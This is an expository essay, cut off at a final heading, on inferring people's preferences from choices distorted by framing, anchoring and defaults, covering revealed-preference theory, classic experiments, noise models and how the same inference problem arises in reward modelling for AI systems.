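# Inferring What People Value from Choices Shaped by Irrelevant Influences

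## Choice as evidence of what people value

Revealed preference is the practice of inferring how a person ranks options from what they choose. If a customer orders tea when coffee was on the same menu at the same price, an economist infers that she prefers tea. Economists use such inferences to predict demand and, more ambitiously, to judge whether a policy makes people better off. The economist Douglas Bernheim gives the example of a policy that leads a woman named Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. Whether she is better off looks like a matter of opinion, so the economist instead asks whether she would choose the salad over the sandwich, which data can answer. This substitution assumes that each person is the best judge of her own well-being, that her judgements come from coherent and stable preferences, and that she chooses in order to benefit herself.

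The second premise causes most of the difficulty, because people choose differently when the default, the order of the options or the wording changes, even if nothing they would consider important has changed. Economists, philosophers and, more recently, designers of machine-learning systems have had to ask whether such choices can still show what a person values.

### From utility to the weak axiom

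The founders of modern consumer theory in the 1870s, among them William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras, explained demand by utility. They took utility to be an amount of pleasure, which nobody could observe. In the 1930s and 1940s economists gave up the amounts and kept only the ranking of options as better or worse. In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands traces each of these moves to a wish to base the theory more firmly on observation, and adds that economists never agreed on what its empirical content was.

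In 1938 Paul Samuelson argued that the critics of utility had not taken their criticism far enough. If we cannot learn by introspection how utility behaves, we cannot learn that way how a person trades one good against another at the margin either. Economists accepted the usual shape of those trade-offs mainly because it led to plausible demand curves, so their argument was circular. Samuelson proposed making assumptions directly about what people buy.

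The central assumption is the weak axiom of revealed preference. In words: if a person chooses *x* when she could have had *y*, she does not at another time choose *y* when she could have had *x*. In symbols, write *c*(*A*) for the option she chooses from a menu *A*. For any two different options *x* and *y* that are both on menu *A* and menu *B*,

if *c*(*A*) = *x*, then *c*(*B*) ≠ *y*.

For shopping data, where the menu is everything the shopper can afford, Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, state the test in terms of prices. Let *p*₁ and *x*₁ be the prices and the basket on one occasion, and *p*₂ and *x*₂ those on another. If *p*₁·*x*₁ ≥ *p*₁·*x*₂, the shopper could have bought the second basket on the first occasion and did not, so she has revealed a preference for the first. The weak axiom then requires *p*₂·*x*₂ < *p*₂·*x*₁, which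 means that she could not afford the first basket when she bought the second.

A shopper's purchases can be inconsistent. Suppose that in week one apples cost $1 and pears $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears for $10. She could have bought 6 apples and 2 pears for the same price. In week two apples cost $2 and pears $1, and she buys 6 apples and 2 pears for $14, though her old basket would have cost only $8. She has revealed a preference for each basket over the other, and no fixed ranking in which more fruit is better than less can explain both purchases.

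Hendrik Houthakker extended the requirement in 1950 to chains of choices, so that choosing *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x* also counts as a failure. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that a finite list of prices and purchases passes a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's test exactly when some utility function could have produced all the purchases. This made the theory usable, since researchers only ever have finite lists.

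Passing the test shows that some ranking fits a person's choices, but not that this ranking is the person's own view of what is good. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine someone who, through a mental fault or a bad rule of thumb, always picks the option that makes him least happy. His choices are perfectly consistent, but an economist who read them in the usual way would get the order of his desires backwards.

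### Why economists preferred choices to reports

Economists have long distrusted the obvious alternative to studying choices, which is to ask people what they want or how they feel. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim 2008) points out that a man told at gunpoint to say that he is extremely happy will say so. Milder pressures also lead people to overstate their happiness. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with James Andreoni, very few people rated their present happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, but such low ratings were common for past happiness. Bernheim and Andreoni also asked one group how happy they would feel after some bad event, and another group what number they would report after it. The second group gave higher numbers, which suggests that people know they overstate their happiness.

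Rating scales are also hard to interpret, because respondents decide for themselves what a 4 means. Patients who have had a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse the operation. Perhaps they have moved the midpoint of the scale to fit their new lives.

A spoken answer is just as observable as a purchase, which weakens the traditional argument for relying on choices, which is that they are observable and feelings are not. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) reject Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's view that only evidence about choices should count in testing an economic theory. They argue that no science permanently fixes what counts as evidence. Physicists, for example, came to detect particles that had once been purely theoretical. Dietrich and List see no reason in principle for economists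 to exclude verbal reports or physiological measurements.

Bernheim has a better argument for relying on choice. A policy maker has to select among alternatives for someone's benefit. When people choose for themselves, they weigh the many sides of their experience for that same purpose, whereas their purpose in a survey is to answer the questions. At a party, Norma may say that wine would make her happier but take a soda because she has to drive home. Her choice takes the drive into account, which her use of the word "happy" did not. Bernheim still uses reports as clues to what people would choose when the analyst has no well-informed choices to go on. The argument is persuasive for choices people have thought about, but much less so when they have simply left a box ticked.

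### One question, two answers

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) gives such an example. An internet company wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. It can either get each customer's permission first (opt-in) or use the data unless she objects (opt-out). Suppose 40% of customers share their data under opt-in and 65% under opt-out. These figures are invented, but earlier research on online consent found a difference in the same direction.

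Customers are free to choose between the same two outcomes under both the opt-in and opt-out policies. Yet an analyst who sees only the opt-in figures concludes that most customers prefer privacy, while one who sees only the opt-out figures concludes that most prefer to share. These conclusions contradict each other, so the choices cannot simply reveal what customers prefer.

The default here is a *frame*, a feature of the choice situation that can affect what people choose but that the analyst judges irrelevant to how good the options are for them. Other frames include the order in which a web page lists its options and the features an advertisement emphasizes. A *framing effect* is a change in people's choices caused by changing the frame but not the options.

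Let *Y*(0) be what a customer would do under opt-in and *Y*(1) what she would do under opt-out, with 1 for sharing and 0 for not sharing, and let *Y*\* be the outcome she prefers. Because the default is a frame, *Y*\* is the same under both policies. The usual inference assumes that her choice always matches her preference, so *Y*(0) = *Y*\* = *Y*(1). If that held for every customer, and the company assigned customers to the two policies at random, the sharing rates would be equal apart from sampling error. They differ by 25 points, so the usual inference can't hold for every customer. At least a quarter of the customers would act differently under the two policies, and each of those customers would act against her preference under one of them.

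Sensible customers may behave this way too, because finding the right setting can take a few minutes that a busy person would rather spend elsewhere. Goldin and Reck still treat that time as part of the frame, as long as it does not change which outcome the person would like to end up with.

The label "frame" depends on a judgement, though, as their own counterexample shows. Someone picks hot chocolate over ice cream in winter and ice cream over hot chocolate in summer. If we consider only the two-item menu, these choices break the weak axiom. Yet nobody would call them a framing effect, because the season changes how good each item is. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) claims more generally that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. An analyst who treats the season as relevant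 and the default as irrelevant has already relied on something outside the choices.

Pooling customers from both policies does not measure their preferences, because the pooled rate depends on how many customers the company puts under each policy. If it puts half under each, 52.5% of them share. If it puts nine in ten under opt-out, 62.5% share, even though the customers' preferences are the same. The company also cannot identify the customers whose choices the default changed, because it normally sees each customer choose only once, and a single choice cannot violate the weak axiom. Goldin and Reck show that, with added assumptions, the sharing rates under the two policies can be used together to estimate the preferences of customers who would choose the same way under either policy.

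### Random error and systematic influence

Any set of choices contains slips, but slips alone would not produce this puzzle. Suppose that 40% of customers want to share, and that every customer ticks the wrong box one time in ten under either policy. The company then observes 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 42%, sharing under both opt-in and opt-out. The slips raise the figure by two percentage points but create no difference between the policies. If the company could ask one customer many times, and her slips were independent, about nine in ten of her answers would be correct and her preference would soon be clear.

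A default is different because it pushes choices in the same direction each time, so asking a customer again under the same default repeats its influence. Adding more customers does not remove that influence either, and only shows more precisely what people do under each default. With 1,000 customers under each policy, each rate has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. With a million, the error falls to about a tenth of a point, but the 25-point gap between the rates remains.

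### Three things an analyst may be after

Analysts studying "what customers prefer" pursue at least three different things, which the discussion so far has treated as one. They need different evidence for each.

Some economists treat choices themselves as the standard of welfare. Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed such a framework, and Bernheim lists several possible reasons to accept it: choices may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deferring to them may lead to better government, or respect for choice may matter in itself. Economists can apply this standard without a theory of what goes on in the chooser's head. However, it yields contradictory judgments about welfare when the choices conflict.

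Others try to infer a mental ranking that lies behind people's choices and may differ from them. According to DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, most behavioural economists have moved to such a view. A person's "true" preferences might be, for instance, those she would have acted on without the distorting influence. Rubinstein and Salant argue that economists cannot do without mental preferences. They describe a game in which two players each pick *a* or *b*. Both players like it best when both pick *a*, next best when both pick *b*, and least when they fail to match. Everyone would call the first outcome better than the second, but no choice in the game reveals this ranking, because neither player controls what the other does and so neither ever chooses between those two outcomes. A weakness of this approach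 is that the mental ranking may not exist. Bernheim, for one, suspects that people form judgements only when they need them.

The third target is well-being, meaning how well a person's life goes for her or how it feels to her. Some economists try to infer it from choices, and others try to measure it through surveys or brain activity.

A customer's choices, her informed ranking of the options, and how her life feels to her can all differ. Suppose a customer leaves the box alone under either policy, so she shares her data under opt-out but not under opt-in. If she had read the terms, she would have ranked privacy first. Yet the targeted advertising never bothers her, and it occasionally shows her something she is glad to find. An analyst who defers to choice has two conflicting choices and must either leave the matter open or find a reason to set one aside. An analyst who goes by her informed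 ranking should recommend privacy, while one who cares only about how her life feels should recommend sharing. More data on defaults would not settle which analyst is right, because they disagree about what to measure.

Even perfectly consistent choices can fail to reveal what would make a person best off. Bernheim describes a man who must either split a cash prize equally with a partner or keep all of it. He splits it to avoid guilt, but he might have been happier if someone else had imposed the unequal division. An economist could try to test this by letting him delegate the decision, but he would then be responsible for delegating it, and the guilt would return. He may choose the equal split every time it is offered, and so satisfy the weak axiom, without his choices ever showing whether he would be better off with the imposed division.

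### The same inference in machine learning

Designers of AI systems make this inference too, often from far more data. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes behaviour, such as taxi drivers' recorded routes, and searches for a reward function, a numerical description of what an agent wants, that would make the behaviour sensible. This requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions, commonly that drivers take better routes more often than worse ones. If the drivers took the motorway mainly because their navigation app listed it first, the program would wrongly infer that they prefer motorways. A *reward model* is trained on human ratings or comparisons. For example, people mark the better of two chatbot answers, and the model learns to give each answer a score *r*. In a common version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*r*(A)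 − *r*(B)))), so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The formula allows for random mistakes by raters, but if the raters share a preference for longer answers that they could not justify, longer answers get higher scores and the chatbot learns to write them.

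## Testing whether the context is moving the choices

To test whether a default, a wording or the order of a list affects people's choices, an experimenter can change that feature and keep the options the same. She can show the two versions to different people, or show both to the same person, minutes or months apart, but each design misses something.

### Ways to run the test

The standard design randomly assigns each person to one of two frames. The two groups then have the same mix of tastes apart from sampling error, so any difference in their choices larger than sampling error would explain must come from the frame. Nobody sees both frames, so nobody can try to look consistent. But the design reveals only the net movement. If switching frames pushes 20% of people towards an option and another 20% away from it, the two groups will choose it at about the same rate. Suppose instead that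 72% of one group and 22% of the other choose the option. As with the opt-in and opt-out rates, the 50-point gap is only the smallest possible share of people who would answer differently under the two frames. The true share could be as high as 94%, because the people who choose the option under one frame may be entirely different from those who would choose it under the other.

Asking each person both versions of a question shows who switches, but the first answer can affect the second. Someone who remembers it may repeat it to seem consistent, or may notice the manipulation and think harder. Carelessness also produces switching. A person who ticks the wrong one of two boxes one time in ten will contradict herself 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) when asked the same question twice. The experimenter therefore also has to repeat the same version, and check whether people switch more often between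 versions than they do when the version stays the same.

Randomising the order helps with the memory problem. Half the people see version A first and half see version B first. Comparing only their first answers gives a clean randomised test of the frame's effect. If people answer A differently when they have already seen B, the earlier question has influenced their answer. If everyone sees A and then B, the experimenter cannot separate the effect of the frame from the effect of coming second.

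Retesting after weeks or months gives people time to forget their first answers. But a different answer may then reflect a real change of taste, and an identical one may only mean that the same frame influenced both answers. A result from one setting also may not carry over to another. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored how closely the choices of 1,055 supermarket customers in China fitted a stable utility function. Each customer received one score for two years of meat and vegetable purchases and another for 22 experimental decisions about dividing money between two risky accounts. The two scores were uncorrelated. Another 302 customers did three experimental tasks, and their scores across those tasks were moderately correlated. The study measured consistency, not susceptibility to frames, but the same caution probably applies to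 both.

### The disease problem

The best-known framing experiment randomised the wording of the choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting an imaginary disease expected to kill 600 people in the United States. One group of 152 read that under the first programme "200 people will be saved", while the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that under the first "400 people will die", while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the group told about lives saved, 72% chose the first programme, compared with 22% in the group told about deaths.

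Tversky and Kahneman explain this by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life gained or lost matters to them a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people then feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 seems worse than saving 200 for certain. Losing 600 also feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so a two-thirds chance of losing 600 seems better than losing 400 for certain.

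The effect has held up in far larger samples, but at a smaller size. The Many Labs project, in which research groups repeated 13 well-known psychology experiments, ran this one with 6,344 people in 36 samples. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) gives the result as a Cohen's *d* of 0.62, meaning a gap of 0.62 standard deviations. The original experiment's *d* was about 1.2, using the usual conversion from percentages. *Online panels in social science research* illustrates the smaller effect in percentages. In one panel, 63.7% chose the certain programme when the wording was about lives saved and 37.1% when it was about deaths. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, the figures were 73.7% and 41.0%. About a quarter of the Mechanical Turk participants had met the problem before, but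 this made no detectable difference to the size of the effect.

Rachev and colleagues gave the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries in the spring of 2020, during a real outbreak. They found a larger effect than Many Labs had, and it was larger still among people who reported more stress or more worry about the virus. The effect also varied widely between countries. They recruited through social media, and nearly three-quarters of their participants were women, so the comparison with Many Labs is rough.

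Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, reports that changes in the task and design alter the size of the framing effect but don't eliminate it. He also says that about a quarter of each original group, those who chose against the majority, did not show the effect. An experiment cannot establish this if each person sees only one wording. A student who chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved might have chosen it under the other wording too, or might have switched to the certain programme.

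### Choosing a bet and pricing it

An experimenter can also keep the description fixed and ask for a different kind of answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), using pairs of bets with nearly equal average values. In one pair, the "P bet" gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The "$ bet" gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94.

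In their first experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. No real money was at stake. If both answers express one preference, the bet a student chooses should also get the higher price. But 127 students (73%) set a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% never made it.

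Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little. On average the students asked $3.56 more for a $ bet than it would pay. When choosing, people have no such starting point. A second experiment, in which 66 students named buying prices for 49 pairs of bets, fits this account. Increasing the $ bet's prize relative to the P bet's prize raised the prices people put on the $ bet but did not affect how often they chose it. The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

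The third experiment used real money and more repetition. Fourteen students chose one bet from each of six pairs three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. They then priced the bets three times in the same way. They still chose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet in 32% of cases, compared with 5% for the opposite combination.

The experimenter interviewed eleven of the students afterwards and tried to talk them out of the reversal. Part of the argument was a "money pump". Suppose a student prices the $ bet at $6 and the P bet at $4 but would rather play the P bet. The experimenter sells him the $ bet for $6, lets him swap it for the P bet, and buys that back for $4. The student has lost $2 and has neither bet. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more only after hearing about the money pump, and two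 refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same kind of reversal among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average.

### Prices from arbitrary numbers

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, such as wine, chocolates and computer accessories, worth about $70 on average. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A random device could make either answer binding. Since the digits are effectively random, they should have nothing to do with taste. Yet students with numbers above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the rest, depending on the product. For a cordless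 keyboard, the fifth of students with the lowest numbers offered $16 on average, and the fifth with the highest offered $56.

The students were consistent in other ways. More than 95% of them valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball and the better wine more than the ordinary one. An economist who saw only these comparisons would find nothing wrong.

The students may not have known what a keyboard was worth, but Ariely and colleagues later found a similar effect when people priced something they had just experienced. People listened to an unpleasant noise and then named the payment they would need to hear it again. One group had first considered whether they would do it for 10 cents, and another for 50 cents. Over nine trials the first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60, and the gap did not close with experience. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted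 longer. Asking one person repeatedly would therefore have produced sensible, orderly answers, and the influence of the starting number was visible only because people had been randomly assigned to different ones.

Another experiment measured how one frame affects the response to the next. Forty-four students heard three different unpleasant noises, each with its own suggested payment. The suggestions rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for half the students and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for the other half. For the first noise, the rising group asked for 34 cents on average and the falling group asked for 73. For the third noise, the rising group still asked for less (45 cents against 63), even though its suggestion was now 90 cents and the falling group's was 10. The first suggestion affected the students' answers more than the latest one did, although it had come with a different noise. An experimenter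 who used only the answers for the third noise would have concluded that high suggestions lower people's demands.

The large replications provide more evidence about judgements of fact than about how much people are willing to pay, a question with no correct answer. According to *Ok Google*, an article on collecting psychological data through voice assistants, Many Labs confirmed that an arbitrary number shifts people's estimates of quantities such as the number of babies born in the United States each day.

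### When noise looks like a reversal

People who both choose and price bets make mistakes, and mistakes alone will produce some reversals. It might seem that they should produce equal numbers in each direction, but that is wrong. Let *p* be the share of cases in which a person really prefers the P bet, *r* the chance of a slip when choosing, and *s* the chance of a slip when pricing. The two kinds of reversal then have these probabilities:

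choose P, price $ higher: *p*(1 − *r*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*r*(1 − *s*)

choose $, price P higher: *p**r*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*s*

Subtracting the second from the first gives (2*p* − 1)(*s* − *r*). This is zero only if half of people prefer each bet or the two tasks have the same error rate. If 30% prefer the P bet, and people make errors 40% of the time when choosing but 5% when pricing, the two rates are 27.5% and 13.5%. The observed rates in Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment were 27.1% and 12.7%.

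However, as long as people are right more often than wrong, slips of this kind cannot make most choices favour one bet and most prices favour the other. That is what happened in all three experiments. In the first, students chose the P bet 51% of the time but priced it higher only 12% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that no value of *p* fitted their data, and they rejected even the closest candidate, an even split. The 51% is close enough to half that chance could have put it above half. But noise could then explain the result only if the students had been choosing almost at random, and they rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong").

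This model gives everyone the same error rates. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) allows people to differ in both their preferences and their errors. Suppose a lottery is always worth $25 to someone, but her estimate of its value is off by an amount with a standard deviation of $10 when she chooses and $5 when she names a price. She will take a certain $20 over the lottery 31% of the time, but price the lottery below $20 only 16% of the time. A researcher would wrongly conclude that choosing makes her more cautious. If the lottery were always worth $15 to her, the figures would be 69% and 84%, and the researcher would make the opposite mistake.

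Researchers have usually tested whether the share of people who choose the safer option equals the share whose prices favour it. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that stable preferences imply equal shares only under strong assumptions, such as identical noise in the two tasks. They worked out which pairs of shares are possible under weaker assumptions, then checked the results of 323 experiments from the earlier literature and 424 in which the same people had both chosen and priced. In the table, "symmetric" noise is as likely to push an answer up as down. The percentages show how many experiments reject the combination of stable preferences and the named assumption.

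| Assumption added to stable preferences | Earlier experiments (323) | Same people chose and priced (424) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical noise in both tasks | 67% | 55% |
| Symmetric noise unrelated to preferences, and symmetric preferences | 20% | 12% |
| Symmetric noise unrelated to preferences | 9% | 0.5% |
| Symmetric noise only | 3% | 0% |

So most of the evidence that economists and psychologists have cited against stable preferences is compatible with them, partly because the weaker tests are easy to pass. If we assume only that the noise is symmetric, any two shares within 50 percentage points of each other pass.

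Preferences look much less stable when O'Donoghue and colleagues link each person's choices to the prices she gave than when the same data are summarized as group percentages. They sorted the 424 experiments into 84 sets, each built around one lottery, and assumed that preferences and errors follow normal distributions. They rejected equal average preferences in 77% or 82% of the sets, depending on the estimation method. The differences had no overall direction, contrary to the usual view that choosing makes people more cautious than pricing. Choices were more cautious when the alternatives were a sure amount and a lottery with two outcomes, while prices were more cautious when the lottery had three. Some of the rejections may result from assuming normality, since the prices people gave were visibly skewed.

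Noise explains the other two findings less well. In the disease problem, clear majorities of the two groups chose opposite options. Both groups answered the same kind of question, so there is no obvious reason for one wording to produce far more errors than the other. In the anchoring experiments, errors that average out to zero would not make the average price vary with students' social security numbers.

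### How much a shift costs

A large shift in choices need not mean a large loss to anyone. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, complain that behavioural economists have documented many departures from rationality but have seldom measured how much they matter. For a person who gets utility *u*(*i*) from option *i* and *u*\* from the best option available, the expected loss from choosing badly is

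Σ [*u*\* − *u*(*i*)] × P(*i*),

where P(*i*) is the probability of choosing *i* and the sum runs over all the options. An experiment on framing measures how P(*i*) changes. It says nothing about the term in square brackets. If a frame leads half of all people to give up something worth $1 to them, the average loss is 50 cents. If it leads 2% to give up something worth $10,000, the average loss is $200.

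Manski and Sheshinski's main example is the disease problem. Both programmes save 200 people on average. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average number of survivors, is indifferent between them, so a swing of 50 percentage points in choices might have left no participant worse off. Participants could not report indifference because, as Kühberger notes, neither Tversky and Kahneman nor most of their successors allowed "no preference" as an answer.

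Something still had to tip the indifferent people toward different options under the two wordings, so the objection does not eliminate the framing effect. It also does not show that the loss was zero. A person who would accept fewer expected survivors to rule out 600 deaths loses something if the wording leads her to gamble. The experiment did not measure how strongly anyone felt.

Sometimes an experimenter can measure the loss while knowing almost nothing about people's tastes. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. The first was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% took the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning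 $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined bets to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one. Anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever her attitude to risk, therefore loses $10 if deciding on the two parts separately leads her to choose the worse pair.

### What a test result supports

When randomly assigned groups differ by more than sampling error:

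- The feature changed some people's choices in that setting.
- It is still open whether the feature ought to have mattered and, if not, which group's answers come closer to what people prefer.
- The cost to the people affected needs separate evidence about how much they care.

Even if the groups do not differ, the feature may have moved people in opposite directions. A mismatch between people's choices and the prices they give the options counts against stable preferences only under stated assumptions about noise.

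## Deciding which influences should not count

An experiment can show that a new wording or a different time of day changed people's choices. To call the choices inconsistent, an analyst must also judge that the two situations were the same in every way that mattered. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) illustrates this with a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the post-operative period, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. With radiation, all 100 survive the treatment, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after five. Another group read the same figures stated as deaths, and the two groups answered differently. The two descriptions are equivalent, but a patient who has not subtracted the figures from 100, as the designer of the question did, may see two different problems.

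In most cases, we can't use arithmetic to decide whether an influence should count. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, observes in *Normative assumptions* that people see a change in someone's behaviour as irrational only when they consider the reason for it unimportant. He concludes that rationality is mainly a theory about what shouldn't matter.

An analyst cannot avoid this judgement by describing every option in full, as Dietrich and List (2016) show in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*. If "an apple" becomes "an apple from this basket on this occasion", each option appears in only one situation, so no two choices can conflict and any behaviour fits some ranking. Such a ranking is useless for predicting the next choice or for advising anyone. The analyst therefore has to leave some features out of the description, and each omission is a judgement that the feature does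 not matter.

### What moves the chooser

Dietrich and List's own framework makes these judgements explicit. They treat an option as a bundle of properties. A yoghurt may be low-fat, cherry-flavoured and sustainably produced, and its label may have an even number of letters. The shopper attends to only some of these properties, which they call *motivationally salient*. Her choice depends on which properties are salient in that context and on her ranking of bundles of properties, which stays the same across contexts.

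In symbols, let *P*(*x*, *K*) be all the properties that option *x* has in context *K*, and let *M*(*K*) be the properties that are salient there. The chooser sees only the overlap,

*v*(*x*, *K*) = *P*(*x*, *K*) ∩ *M*(*K*),

and she picks an option for which *v*(*x*, *K*) ranks highest.

In *Where do preferences come from?*, an earlier paper, Dietrich and List (2012) apply the idea to cakes. Suppose a woman ranks a cake that is both sweet and healthy first, then one that is only healthy, then one that is only sweet, then one that is neither. She must choose between a healthy cake that isn't sweet and a sweet one that isn't healthy. If both properties are salient, she takes the healthy cake. If she is thinking only about sweetness, the healthy cake counts as having neither property, so she takes the sweet one. Her choice reverses even though her ranking of the bundles of properties stays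 the same.

Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to discover which properties are salient. That question is separate from whether health *ought* to count when we judge which cake is better for her. A property that ought to count is *normatively relevant*. She may overlook a relevant property or respond to an irrelevant one.

The cakes are an example of what Dietrich and List call context-variance, in which the context changes which properties a person cares about. They contrast it with context-relatedness, in which one of the properties she cares about involves the context itself, and illustrate this with an adaptation of Amartya Sen's story of a polite dinner guest. Polite Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, and otherwise prefers bigger fruit. From a basket with two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple, because the banana is the last one. If the host removes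 an apple, both remaining fruits are the last of their kind, so she takes the banana because it is bigger. Her choices violate the weak axiom if the options are described as apples and bananas, but they are consistent if the options are described as bundles of properties, because she ranks "small and polite" above "big", and "big" above "small".

Weak-willed William has the same ranking as Pauline, but the smell of chocolate makes him forget his manners. If the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear to the two apples and the banana, William takes the banana. Dietrich and List suggest that framing effects often involve context-variance, as in William's case, while following a social norm often involves context-relatedness. They do not claim that context-variance is always a failing. The cake buyer's choice may well improve if a poster about heart disease makes her think about her health.

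### Coffee in red cups

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions whether choices can identify which properties are salient to the chooser. In his example, you choose coffee over peppermint tea because you prefer the taste, but the coffee happens to come in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which you care only about the colour of the cup predicts your choice equally well. An experimenter could swap the cups, and if you still took the coffee, she could rule out colour as the deciding property. But coffee also contains caffeine, so she would need to offer decaffeinated coffee as well, and she can run such tests only for properties she has thought of.

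Even a complete record of choices may fit two explanations. Suppose a person always picks the option most similar to the status quo. She may care about similarity to the status quo as such, which would be context-relatedness and perhaps a considered policy. Or she may care about similarity to one particular option, with the status quo determining which one without her noticing, which would be context-variance. Dietrich and List show that both explanations predict the same choices. They suggest using verbal reports, brain data and simplicity to decide between them, but simplicity can favor either explanation, because a short list of salient properties may have to change between contexts and a constant list may have to be long.

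Schwarz also doubts that the framework explains the effects of wording. "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" are true of exactly the same foods, so Dietrich and List can explain different responses to the two labels only by counting them as two properties. Schwarz objects that a full description of the outcome may then no longer determine which bundle of properties the chooser sees.

### Three ways to draw the line

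Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, separate features of an option from features of the act of choosing by imagining that a planner takes over the decision. If he has to give someone a red car or a green car, he can sensibly ask which she would choose, because the colour is the same whoever picks it, so colour is part of the option. A random number she heard before naming a price is part of her act of choosing, and has no role once the planner decides. They call such features ancillary conditions, their term for frames.

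Goldin and Reck instead require that the person's underlying preference be the same with and without the feature. The season in their hot chocolate example fails this requirement. The delegation test gives the same answer, because it is just as cold outside if someone else orders the drink.

Both criteria apply to the season when she drinks it. If she orders in July for delivery in January, the July heat does not affect how good the drink will be, so any influence it has on her order is a framing effect. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, give the similar example of a man who orders lunch a week ahead and whose order depends on whether he is hungry when he places it. How good the meal is depends partly on his hunger when he eats, not when he orders.

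The delegation test is easier to apply because the analyst needs to know only whether a feature would remain if someone else made the choice. She can apply Goldin and Reck's requirement only if she knows whether the feature changes the person's preference, which is what she is trying to find out. They therefore present the requirement as an assumption that defines which features count as frames.

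The analyst could also tell the chooser what influenced her and ask whether it should have. This treats her as the authority on her own life, but she may know little about the influence. Dietrich and List suspect that people can report which properties they considered more easily than what brought those properties to mind. Bernheim and Taubinsky add that if an experimenter points out an inconsistency and asks people to reconsider, they may settle on one answer to please the experimenter even though both were legitimate. Nine of the eleven students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed about their bets changed an answer under persuasion, but some may have given in rather than recognized a mistake.

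### Manners and guilt

Pauline's manners are a hard case for the delegation test. If the host puts a fruit on her plate, nobody can accuse her of taking the last banana. Her politeness therefore matters only when she chooses for herself, and the test puts it in the same category as the random number. This seems wrong as an account of what Pauline values, because she would defend her manners but not the influence of the number. It is still useful to the host, who should give her the banana rather than copy her choice of an apple.

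In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) tried to measure how much the act of choosing matters to people. In some rounds, their 2,365 participants chose how to divide small sums with a partner, for instance whether to take $2 each or keep $4 and leave the partner nothing. In other rounds, a computer imposed the division. Participants rated seven reactions to each outcome, including guilt, pride and financial satisfaction. The researchers used the participants' choices to estimate how much weight each reaction carried, then converted the ratings into dollars.

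On average, participants valued divisions that left their partner with nothing $1.03 more when the computer imposed them than when participants chose them. For the fairer divisions, the difference was $0.37. A planner who relied on people's own choices would therefore overestimate how much they gain from a fairer division by about $0.80. When participants could see which alternative the computer had rejected, the difference fell to $0.17 for the fairer divisions, which could be due to chance, but was still $0.76 for the others. These figures depend on how well people can report their feelings, including their feelings about options they did not choose. Still, they suggest that making the choice oneself can matter a good deal. The delegation test excludes this influence because a planner cannot reproduce it, but that does not show that it is unimportant to the chooser.

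### Three encounters with a vendor

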